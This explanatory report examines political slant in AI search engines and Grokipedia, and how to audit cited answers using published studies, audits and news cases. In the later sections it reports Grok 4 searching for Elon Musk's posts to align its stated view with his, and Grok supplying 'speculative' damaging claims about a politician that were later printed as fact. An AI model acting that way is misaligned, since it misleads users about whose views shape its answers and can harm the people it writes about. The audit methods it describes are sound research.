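# Political slant in AI search engines: whether answers inherit it from their sources, and how to audit cited answers

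## How an AI search engine builds a cited answer, and where slant can enter

An AI search engine retrieves web pages for a question and writes one answer with citations. Some are chatbots with web access, such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini. Others, such as Google's AI Overviews, put a summary above ordinary search results. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links for the user to read, whereas an AI search engine condenses the pages and cites a few of them. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing in the summer of 2025 and found an average of 4.3 distinct links in an AI answer and 10.3 on a first page of ordinary results.

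Many web pages about politics favour one side, and some carry propaganda or conspiracy theories. An answer built from such pages may lean the same way, and the reader sees a single fluent text with little to compare it with.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. The figures come from the institute's Digital News Report 2026, a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette noted that use is not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. People at the political extremes use chatbots for news more than average (16% of the very left-wing, 15% of the very right-wing), which the institute attributes to their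 greater interest in news. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. That is a little under half of the 9% who use chatbots for news in those markets.

These figures cover standalone chatbots, so they leave out people who see an AI summary while searching. Google reports more than 2 billion users of AI Overviews, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found that an overview appeared for 13.7% of them, and markedly less often on politically sensitive topics.

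### Four properties that come apart

*Slant* is a tendency to favour one political side through the choice, emphasis or wording of facts, all of which may be true. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, study slant in the choice and emphasis of facts, which they call "informational bias". They point out that it is hard to detect because no single sentence needs to be false. Fact-checking an answer line by line will therefore miss it. Detecting it requires knowing what the answer could have included but did not.

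Slant is a property of a text, whereas *source lean* is the political position that a rating scheme assigns to a newspaper or website as a whole. *Source reliability* is a separate rating of how accurate and transparent the outlet is. *Claim support* is whether the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it.

An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose that, according to an official forecast, a minimum-wage rise would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 500,000 jobs. The *Lantern*, an accurate newspaper that leans left, prints only the poverty figure. The *Gazette*, an accurate newspaper rated as centre, prints both.

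- One AI answer states that the rise would lift 900,000 people out of poverty, and cites the *Lantern*. The statement is true to the forecast and the page supports it fully. The answer still slants left, because the lost jobs are missing.
- Another answer cites the *Gazette* for the statement that the rise would cost 500,000 jobs and leave poverty unchanged. The page is balanced and the outlet reliable, but the answer misreports it, to the right.
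- A third takes the poverty figure from the *Lantern* and the jobs figure from a right-leaning paper. Both sources lean and the answer does not.

An auditor who rated only the outlets would pass the second answer. One who only compared claims with citations would pass the first.

The same separation appears in real data. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three models with web search for news on 24 topics and compared the outlets with those in Google News. GPT-4o-Mini, an OpenAI model, returned outlets that were both more factual and more right-leaning, so a single "quality" score would have missed the difference in slant. Xu and colleagues found that in AI Overviews the quality of the sources was largely independent of the support for the claims. As Lai and colleagues stress, a "centre" rating marks an outlet's position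 relative to other outlets, and centre outlets frame their stories too, so the rating does not show that a page is neutral.

### From the question to the answer

When a user asks whether Congress should raise the minimum wage, an AI search engine first turns the question into search queries. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, then sends more specific ones after the first results. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step called "query fan-out", in which the model generates a set of related searches and runs them at once.

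For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues recorded the data that ChatGPT's web version streams to the browser, which gives the best outside view of this step. They asked GPT-5.5 Instant 80 questions, 20 times each. It ran an average of 1.45 searches per answer and never searched for the user's exact words. GPT-5.4, a slower "thinking" setting, ran almost 12 searches per answer.

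Slant can enter through the search queries the system writes. Searches for "minimum wage job losses" and "minimum wage poverty reduction" return different pages, and the user doesn't see the query unless the product displays it. In the GPT-5.4 traces, more than half of the searches after the first round used the operator that restricts results to a named website, so the outlet was chosen before any page came back. For questions in Chinese, about 70% of the GPT-5.5 runs searched only in English, so the answers relied on the English-language web. ChatGPT may also use saved memories when it rewrites a question. OpenAI's example is a vegan looking for a restaurant. A saved remark about the user's politics could in principle affect the query in the same way, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

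Retrieval then draws on a pool of pages that has its own slant and quality. Website owners can ask automated crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined these files on several thousand sites and found that 60.0% of reputable news sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. These figures measure what sites permit. They don't show that AI search engines are left with the sites that allow crawling, because many of the 63 crawlers on the list collect training data and play no part in live search, compliance is voluntary, and a site may block one company and admit another. The gap in permission may widen. *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced Google's test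 of a switch that removes a site from its AI answers but leaves it in ordinary results.

*Ranking* decides which pages from the pool the model receives. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) isolated this step in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*. They assembled about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story, and had a language model write 3,723 pairs of queries. Each pair addressed the same aspect of the same story from opposing sides. For example, one query asked whether raising the minimum wage to $10.10 was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the other asked whether the rise would distribute job losses unfairly. They ran the queries through six retrievers, the programs that match queries to documents, five of which compare meanings numerically and one of which counts shared words. All six returned articles that tilted towards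 the query's own side, and they did the same with real questions from two political forums on Reddit. Because the collection was balanced, the supply of articles can't explain the tilt.

It is less clear how far this applies to ChatGPT or Google, because their ranking systems are more elaborate than a bare retriever and they rewrite the user's question before searching. Rewriting should remove most of the effect if it strips out the partisan wording, but not if the new query keeps the user's premise.

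Ordinary search results are a poor guide to what the model receives. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were absent from the first page of Google results for the same search. The retrieved pages also vary between runs. When Jiang and colleagues ran one question 20 times with GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of all candidate pages appeared in only one run.

The search engine then chooses which of the retrieved pages to cite. GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 main candidates per answer and cited 6.5 pages. Pages that ranked higher or came with a longer extract were more likely to be cited. Neither signal is political in itself, but either could favour one side's outlets if they rank better or publish more quotable text. The outlet's name can also affect the choice. The citations don't list every page the engine read. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution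 Crisis in LLM Search Results*, analysed some 14,000 logged answers from spring 2025 and found that Perplexity's models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three to four. Uncited pages can shape an answer, so checking only the references will miss their influence.

The model then writes the answer and has to leave out most of what it retrieved. In one set of tests by Lai and colleagues, eight models each received three full news articles, one each from the left, the centre and the right, and wrote answers that averaged between 64 and 125 words. One example was about the Republican Dan Bishop's victory in a North Carolina special election, which was held because allegations of illegal ballot harvesting had voided the first result. The answer drawn from all three articles gives most of its space to President Trump's rally on the eve of the election and how it energised Republican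 voters. It mentions the voided result only as "controversies related to election fraud". Such an answer can favour one account through what it includes and omits, even if every statement in it is defensible. However, the question asked how Bishop's association with Trump influenced the victory, which may explain some of the emphasis on the rally.

Condensing a page can also remove slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports such an effect in its title, so a slanted page does not necessarily yield an equally slanted summary.

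Finally, the search engine adds citations to its answer, though some of the content may not come from any page. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied commercial questions, replaying each search through the companies' programming interfaces. ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had retrieved, but 46% of the brands it named had no supporting page and came from the model's training instead. The model also added brands familiar from training to its searches and favored websites familiar from training. It may likewise name politicians, think tanks and newspapers without a supporting page, but nobody has measured how often.

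Sometimes an AI search engine answers without searching. In logs analysed by Strauss and colleagues, 24% of answers from GPT-4o and 34% from Gemini, both early 2025 models, showed no page visit even though search was switched on. The logs may have been incomplete, but auditors still have to check that a search took place before they attribute slant to the pages. Some cited pages also do not support the claim they accompany, so a citation does not prove that the claim came from that page.

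### Inheritance, amplification and the model's own slant

When a slanted answer cites slanted pages, the pages may have caused the slant, or the model may already have been slanted and selected pages to match. *Inheritance* is the part of the slant caused by the pages. This definition is counterfactual, so testing for inheritance means keeping the question and the model fixed, swapping the pages, and seeing whether the answer's slant changes.

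Write $S(q, m, D)$ for the average slant of the answers that model $m$ gives to question $q$ from the set of pages $D$, with left negative and right positive. The average runs over repeated answers, because the wording changes from run to run. For left-leaning pages $D_L$ and right-leaning pages $D_R$ on the same story, the effect of the pages is

$$S(q, m, D_R) - S(q, m, D_L).$$

Suppose the answers score +0.5 with the right-leaning pages and −0.1 with the left-leaning ones. Swapping the pages moved the score by 0.6, so the model inherits slant from its sources. The midpoint of the two scores is +0.2. If the two sets of pages were equally far from the middle, that remaining slant must come from the model or from the wording of the question. If both scores had been +0.2, the pages would have contributed nothing to the slant, even if the cited sources looked partisan.

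Lai and colleagues built a dataset to compare answers drawn from different articles. For each of 1,907 questions, they took a left, a centre and a right article on the same story, kept the question only if each article could answer it alone, and had GPT-4o-mini answer from one article at a time. They then split the answers into about 71,400 single facts and labelled them automatically. Roughly two thirds of the facts appeared in answers from more than one side. The remaining third depended on which article the model received. Most of these were not labelled as slanted; those that were made up about 7% of all the facts.

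*Amplification* occurs when the model is given pages from several sides and reproduces one side's slanted facts at a higher rate than another's. Suppose the left-leaning pages contain ten slanted facts and the right-leaning pages contain four, and the answer repeats five from the left and three from the right. The answer amplifies the right because it keeps 75% of the right's slanted facts and 50% of the left's, even though more of the slanted facts it repeats come from the left.

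Someone outside the company usually cannot swap the pages in a live system. Varying the question instead can change both which pages are retrieved and how the model responds to them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten language models with politically loaded wording and found that contested terms alone moved their stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and loaded premises by 1.14. A left-leaning answer to a left-worded question may therefore come from left-leaning pages or from the wording itself.

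A model's own slant can also lead it to inherit slant from its sources. If the model writes a one-sided search query, receives one-sided pages and summarises them faithfully, the slant counts as inherited, because swapping the pages would change the answer. But the model still caused the slant by writing the query. A full diagnosis therefore needs the search queries as well as the pages.

Companies sometimes attribute slant in an answer to its sources. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* recounts how Google responded to complaints that an AI Overview treated a preference for a white doctor differently from a preference for a black one. Google said the response was "picking up particular web pages" and pointed out that Gemini alone did not answer that way. That explanation may well be right, but AI Overviews run on a customised version of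 Gemini, so the comparison changed both the model and the pages. A test of the pages' effect alone would give the same Overview model different pages for the same question, and only Google can run it.

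## Partisan and conspiratorial answers on record

On September 25, 2026, Politico published NewsGuard's audit of chatbots' election answers. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites, and its ratings have political critics. Its analysts asked seven chatbots election questions and checked whether the answers cited "pink slime" sites, which are partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer described a site it cited as partisan.

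Two sites covering Alaska's Senate race, for example, have names that don't show who backs them. American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. Reporting by the Juneau Independent, a local outlet with no connection to The Alaska Independent, identified the backers.

People who visit such sites may notice that something is off. In a study reported in Columbia Journalism Review, more than a third of participants had a good first impression of their assigned site, usually because of its design or the lack of a paywall. Others noticed missing bylines or odd references to local geography. By the end, most participants thought poorly of their site, often because they found nothing new on repeat visits. A reader who sees the site cited in a chatbot's answer gets its name and a link, but none of those clues.

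ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 54.2% each, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the gap between ChatGPT and Copilot is four answers.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. These shares add up exactly to the 48.2% total, so no answer cited partisan sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If that fully explains the gap, the chatbots themselves did not favor either side. For example, if the left-leaning networks published three times as many pages on these races, a retriever that ignored politics would return them about three times as often, which is close to the ratio NewsGuard found. Testing this requires a baseline count of the pages each side published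 on the same races.

The chatbots failed both in selecting these sites from everything their searches returned and in not saying who runs them. In 7.7% of the answers, the text named only a partisan site as a source, regardless of any other links that followed. Counting citations doesn't show whether the answers shared the sites' slant, since a chatbot could take a correct polling date from The Alaska Navigator without adding any slant.

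NewsGuard also sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini as a remedy for the problem it documented. Politico did not replicate the audit. The counts are easy to check, since an answer either links to a site or doesn't. NewsGuard had more discretion in choosing the questions, which involved twelve particular sites, six on each side. The 48.2% rate therefore applies to questions chosen with those sites in mind, and the rate for election questions in general may be much lower.

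### Grokipedia's sources

Elon Musk's company xAI owns Grokipedia, an encyclopedia it launched on October 27, 2025, as an alternative to Wikipedia. Musk calls Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". xAI's language model Grok writes Grokipedia's articles.

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of the roughly 885,000 articles in Grokipedia at launch with Wikipedia's. About 56% carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia, and these were close copies. Grok had rewritten the rest more freely. The notice was missing from 93.1% of articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, so the two encyclopedias differ more on subjects where slant matters.

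The rewritten articles drew on worse sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sites whose reliability they have often debated, and they blacklist the worst. Of the articles without the notice, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted site, compared with 0.9% of the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. Among Grokipedia's controversial entries, 85.5% cited a site that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of the equivalent Wikipedia entries, according to DiResta in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

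Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 34 citations of the conspiracy site InfoWars and 42 of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront in Grokipedia, and none of either in Wikipedia. Grokipedia's article "Clinton body count" used InfoWars' lists of deaths among the Clintons' associates to argue for scrutiny beyond "mainstream dismissals". Dezső noted in *Elon Musk’s latest move* that Grokipedia also highlights an "empirical basis" for the "white genocide" conspiracy theory.

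Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's list is a little unfair, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though the study was independent of it. But a second set of ratings, which combines several expert assessments of news sites, gave a similar result. Sites in its upper range made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Neither scheme rates most of the sites the two encyclopedias cite. The worst sites accounted for only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations.

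Grokipedia also cited Grok, the model that wrote it. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations that users of X, Musk's social network, had held with Grok and then shared. In one, a user asked Grok for damaging information about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok replied with results it described as "some solid, some speculative". A claim from that reply appeared in the opening of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article, with the conversation cited as its source.

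This makes Grokipedia hard to audit as a source. If an AI search engine repeats the sentence about Verhofstadt and cites the article, an auditor who checks the claim against that page will find it fully supported and won't see the request for dirt, which is one link further back. Likewise, an audit that rates only the cited domain will record "grokipedia.com" and miss InfoWars as the underlying source.

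Musk's own statements enter Grokipedia more directly, because it accepts what people publish about themselves as a valid primary source. Prospect points out that his account of his views and motives can therefore displace what journalists have reported about him.

### Which way Grokipedia leans

Studies that compare the two encyclopedias generally place Grokipedia to the right of Wikipedia. They disagree about whom it favours.

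Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, collected articles from both encyclopedias on 1,394 members of government from around the world. They based each politician's ideology on expert ratings of the politician's party. Four language models, used in place of human coders, then rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased.

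Grokipedia's bias was most closely tied to parties' economic positions. When a politician's party stood one standard deviation further to the economic right, the Grokipedia article scored 0.22 points more favourable, while Wikipedia showed no significant effect. Greater party support for gay rights went with slightly more favourable articles in Wikipedia but slightly less favourable ones in Grokipedia. Even Grok, one of the judges, rated Grokipedia slightly more biased than Wikipedia.

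Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, so the overall percentages depend heavily on which models are used as judges, though all four agreed on which encyclopedia was less neutral. Vlahos and colleagues did not compare the models' ratings with human coders' ratings.

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a different measure on the biographies of 1,614 past and present American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated how likely the writer was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. They averaged the difference between the two over all the sentences in a biography to get its lean. In the February 2026 snapshot, 89% of Republican biographies leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. The average lean of Democratic biographies was nearly the same in both.

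That average conceals a pattern. Let $x$ be a politician's position on a standard left–right scale computed from votes in Congress, with liberals below zero and conservatives above. For the 1,022 politicians who have such a score, the typical shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia in November 2026 was

$$0.067 + 0.227x,$$

where a positive number means a move to the right. A Republican at $x = 0.5$ moves right by 0.18. A Democrat at $x = -0.5$ moves left by about 0.05, and one near $-0.3$ stays put. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

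They also looked for Musk's influence and found none. Republicans in 27 races where Musk's America PAC had spent at least $100,000 shifted about as far as 31 others in comparable races without its money. A test of this size would have missed a small extra shift.

Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. A biography that gives more room to a conservative's positions may score as more conservative without endorsing any of them. Still, some of the shift looks like framing. Both encyclopedias report that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban in 2019, but Grokipedia opens the sentence by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

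The two studies agree about the right but differ on the left. In the ratings of Vlahos and colleagues, social liberals fare worse in Grokipedia, while in Koch and Posztos's data, the most liberal Democrats get biographies that read as more liberal than Wikipedia's. Both findings could be true, because a text can sound liberal and still be unflattering. The first study also uses an international sample and relies on party positions, while the second uses an American sample and relies on individual votes.

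Earlier studies don't settle how Grokipedia's political slant compares with Wikipedia's. Vlahos and colleagues describe a study of six pairs of articles in which both encyclopedias mostly framed their subjects from the left, Grokipedia somewhat less so. In another study, of 395 introductions, Grokipedia's articles on American politics were more flattering than Wikipedia's and gave less room to conflict. Triedman and Mantzarlis had the opposite impression from Grokipedia's entries on Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, and Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, which played up controversies, but they read only a few such entries closely. The early studies also used a version of Grokipedia with far longer articles. For the politicians Vlahos and colleagues examined, the average length later fell from about 15,500 words to 6,500.

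The disagreement affects how to audit a chatbot that cites Grokipedia. If Koch and Posztos are right, the chatbot will draw on right-leaning material when it answers questions about conservative Republicans and left-leaning material when it answers questions about very liberal Democrats. An audit that averages over all politicians would then understate the slant in individual answers.

### When chatbots cite Grokipedia

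In January 2026 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, used Grokipedia as a source. In the tests, described in Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, ChatGPT drew on it for claims about the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell, and in answering questions about Richard Evans, the historian who testified as an expert in the libel case involving the Holocaust denier David Irving. ChatGPT did not use Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that Grokipedia's content also appeared in Claude's answers.

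The difference may come from how much has been written about each subject. Thousands of pages discuss the media's treatment of Trump, and far fewer cover the ownership of an Iranian phone company. Researchers call a topic with few reliable pages a *data void*, because whatever exists on it, good or bad, will dominate the search results. Grokipedia is well placed to fill such gaps. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, says it is good at finding tidbits in remote corners of the internet, and a page full of obscure details will match an obscure question whether or not the details are right. This explanation fits both the questions where the Guardian found Grokipedia cited and those where it didn't, but a handful of questions can't confirm it.

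OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's search draws on a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and applies safety filters against links "associated with high-severity harms". Such a filter for dangerous material would not catch an encyclopedia article that overstates a company's ties to a government. If there was a failure, it was in the choice of source, and OpenAI in effect defended choosing broadly.

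A chatbot that cites Grokipedia may also pass on outdated information. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decision on any suggestion since late April. Archived copies of about 480 pages showed no change to the text either. In August the entry on SpaceX still didn't mention the company's June 12 stock-market flotation, though several users had suggested adding it. Until April the system had accepted about three quarters of factual corrections, so people with errors in their biographies lost an effective way to fix them.

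### A misread book and a search for Musk's opinion

A sound source can also lead to a false answer, though the sources in the cases so far were poor. In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews across the United States, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell asked how many Muslims had been president. The overview answered that there had been one, Barack Obama. Obama is a Christian. The Associated Press reported that the overview cited a chapter in an academic book by historians, which discussed the conspiracy theory about Obama's religion without endorsing it. Google said it was acting swiftly to fix errors of this kind, which broke its content policies.

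In this case, the search engine retrieved a suitable page, but the language model misreported it. The cited chapter rejected the conspiracy theory that the answer repeated, so the answer did not inherit the theory from its source. An audit that only rated the source would have passed the answer, although the error is obvious to anyone who reads the chapter.

In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The searches Grok displayed included one on X for Elon Musk's posts about the conflict. It then answered "Israel". TechCrunch saw similar behaviour when it asked about immigration. Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the text that xAI gives Grok before each conversation, and suspected that the model had inferred that Musk's opinion should count. xAI gave a similar explanation.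 It said that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions and looked up what the company or Musk had said, to align itself with them. xAI said it had changed Grok's instructions.

Grok may well have read Musk's posts correctly, but the slant came from its search query, which limited the evidence to his views. Checking claims against the cited pages would find nothing wrong with such an answer, and a rating of the cited domain would identify the source only as "x.com". Grok's list of searches revealed the behaviour, but many AI search engines don't show theirs. Willison's question was also unusual because it asked which side Grok itself supported. A question about what happened in Gaza last week may lead to an ordinary news search.

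### Forum AI's study of election answers

A much larger test came in May 2026 from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that, taken together, the chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time".

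The word "or" makes that figure hard to interpret, because an answer fails whether it gets a date wrong, gives only one party's argument or cites a poor website. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error. If those were all the failures of accuracy, more than half of the answers failed only on bias or on their choice of sources. Rating bias and sources takes more judgement than spotting a wrong date, so the result depends on how strictly the raters applied those two criteria. A very strict standard could fail nearly any short answer for omitting something.

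The combined rate also doesn't show which step failed. Poor source selection points to retrieval, but a biased answer could come from the pages, the model or the wording of the question, and a factual error could come from the page or the summary of it. Diagnosing the failure would require separate rates for the three criteria and the overlap between them. An answer that fails on both sources and bias may have inherited its slant from the sources. Failure on bias alone suggests that the model introduced the slant.

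### How often this happens in ordinary use

The reports above show that each kind of failure occurs, but not how common it is in everyday answers, because they come from people who were looking for failures or noticed a striking one.

In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) searched a database of AI answers kept by the search-marketing firm Ahrefs and found 356,200 citations of Grokipedia by March 2026, compared with 24.9 million of Wikipedia. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Storyboard18 reported that Ahrefs' data also included about 8,600 Gemini answers and 7,700 Copilot answers citing Grokipedia, but only 567 AI Overviews and two Perplexity answers.

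Another marketing firm, Profound, put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's daily citations at 0.01 to 0.02%, according to Storyboard18. Jiang and colleagues observed six or seven citations per ChatGPT answer, so very roughly one answer in a thousand would cite Grokipedia. A user could go months without seeing it cited, but questions about obscure Iranian companies might turn it up much sooner.

These numbers are averages that include questions about recipes, software and shopping, so the share among political questions could be many times higher. They also exclude pages that a chatbot reads without citing.

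Citation rates also change quickly. By April 2026 Grokipedia had lost visibility in AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026). Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported that Reddit, a much larger source, fell from an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT's citations in late July and early August to 0.52% in mid-August. Promptwatch, which counted the citations, suspected that ChatGPT had changed how it selects sources but could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. If the change was real, an audit from July would have described a different mix of sources from the one users saw three weeks later.

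A proper estimate of how often AI search engines give partisan or conspiratorial answers would need a random sample of the political questions people ask, with the answers they received. The companies that run the search engines hold those records. Outside auditors have to write or borrow their questions, and the rate they find depends on which questions they pick.

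## Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

The choice of questions can change an audit's result more than tenfold. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how often Google showed an AI Overview in December 2025. An overview appeared for 93.8% of searches asking what each member of Congress or runner-up in the last election was known for, but for 8.1% of searches that were trending on Google, the kind that Xu and colleagues tested. Neither figure is the rate for political questions in general.

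### Real, trending and provocative questions

Auditors don't have the companies' records of what users ask, so they need substitutes. Grossman and colleagues took 5,000 of their 11,500 main queries from ORCAS, a public collection of real searches. An overview appeared for 51.5% of those 5,000, which is probably their best estimate of how often overviews appear in ordinary use. But ORCAS dates from 2020, so it can't contain questions about this year's candidates.

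Autocomplete, the list of suggestions that appears as someone types into a search box, is more current. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes an audit that submitted top Google suggestions about 63 close midterm races, word for word, to seven AI search engines and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. Autocomplete shows that a question is common, but not how common, and people may phrase things differently when they talk to a chatbot. The auditor also has to choose among the suggestions. Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, picked 48 popular Canadian searches to cover a range of emotional tones, from "climate change benefit" to "will climate change kill us".

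Trending searches cover events while the facts are still unsettled. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account supported this. Collecting such cases takes many searches, because only 8.1% of trending searches produced an overview, or about 80 per thousand. For topics that had begun trending within the past five days, the rate was 4.8%.

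Auditors also write questions to provoke failure, for instance by building a false claim into them. These *stress tests* can show that a failure is possible, which conditions bring it on, and how different products cope with the same hard cases. They can't show how often users meet the failure. Let $w_q$ be the share of all users' questions that are question $q$, and $p_q$ the chance that the answer to it fails. The failure rate in everyday use is

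$$R = \sum_q w_q \, p_q.$$

A stress test measures $p_q$ for questions chosen because $p_q$ may be high, but does not measure $w_q$. Suppose one political question in a thousand is loaded, and a search engine fails on 40% of loaded questions and 2% of the others. Its overall failure rate is then 2.04%, and nearly all of its failures come from the other questions.

### Google's objection

For years, Google has answered critics by arguing that their queries don't represent what people usually search for. In *AI Overviews*, a statement from May 2024, the company conceded that some odd and inaccurate answers had appeared, but "generally for queries that people don't commonly do". It said that practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer went viral. When the Pew Research Center published findings on how people use AI summaries, a Google spokesperson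 told Search Engine Journal that the study's set of queries was "skewed" and unrepresentative of search traffic.

The same dispute arose again in April 2026 over a study by the company Oumi. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026), Oumi checked 4,326 AI Overviews and rated 85% accurate with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Supercar Blondie's *Google responds to study* equates the remaining 9% with tens of millions of wrong answers a day. Google spokesperson Ned Adriance objected that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

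This is a sound objection to the tens-of-millions figure. Multiplying Oumi's error rate by Google's traffic assumes that Oumi's questions resemble real searches. If real searches are easier, the true number is lower. Only Google could settle the matter, by checking the answers to a random sample of real searches and publishing the result.

The objection is much weaker against stress tests that make no claim about everyday rates. Google has 2 billion users, so a question that only one in 100,000 of them asks still comes from 20,000 people. A rare question can also become common overnight, as the one about eating rocks did because of a joke. A rumour about a candidate can have the same effect in the last week of a campaign. People who study foreign influence worry that governments will prepare for such moments by publishing false stories for AI search engines to find.

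Auditors who want to study how a search engine handles propaganda also have a practical reason to choose questions about it deliberately. If one question in a thousand touches on a propaganda story, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three, which is too few to learn from.

A good score on a stress test is also more informative than a bad one. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026), which describes a test run with NewsGuard, reports that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives spread by foreign states. A chatbot that rejects a false story when the question is built to mislead it will probably also reject the story when someone asks about it innocently. But a chatbot that fails the misleading question may still answer the innocent one well. Auditors can test both by asking an ordinary version of each question alongside the provocative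 one and reporting the two rates separately.

### How the wording changes the sources

The midterm audit included questions that repeated the main attacks on Democratic candidates in ten decisive races. For these questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% to 4% of citations, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets rose to 8.3%. Innovating for the Public Good attributes the shift to the questions rather than to differences between the search engines.

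Some of that shift is harmless. Ballotpedia has a page on who is running but may have nothing on last month's accusation, so a search engine has to use other sources. Because the audit tested no attacks on Republicans, it can't show whether search engines treat attacks on the two parties alike.

Chatbots also seem to cite more propaganda when questions use loaded wording. In *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the transcript of a Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) event, Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) described asking chatbots neutral, biased and malicious versions of questions. The share of citations to Russian propaganda rose with each step from neutral to malicious, and ChatGPT was the most susceptible.

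*Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (Poudel and Weninger, 2026) found that right-leaning queries returned more left-leaning news outlets. In September 2024, Poudel and Weninger searched for 57 contested topics, such as abortion and book bans, in the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They used three versions of each query: the topic alone, "Trump on" the topic, and "Biden on" the topic. They then scored the outlets in the top 20 results on a scale from extreme left (−3) to extreme right (+3). On all three search engines, the Trump queries returned more left-leaning outlets than the other two versions. The Biden queries didn't differ significantly from the neutral ones.

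Poudel and Weninger offer two explanations. The search engines may deliberately offset the slant of a query, or left-leaning outlets may write more about Trump, since partisan media give a lot of space to their opponents. The second explanation is simpler because it needs no hidden balancing rule. It also fits the timing, since Biden had left the presidential race in July and Trump was still running.

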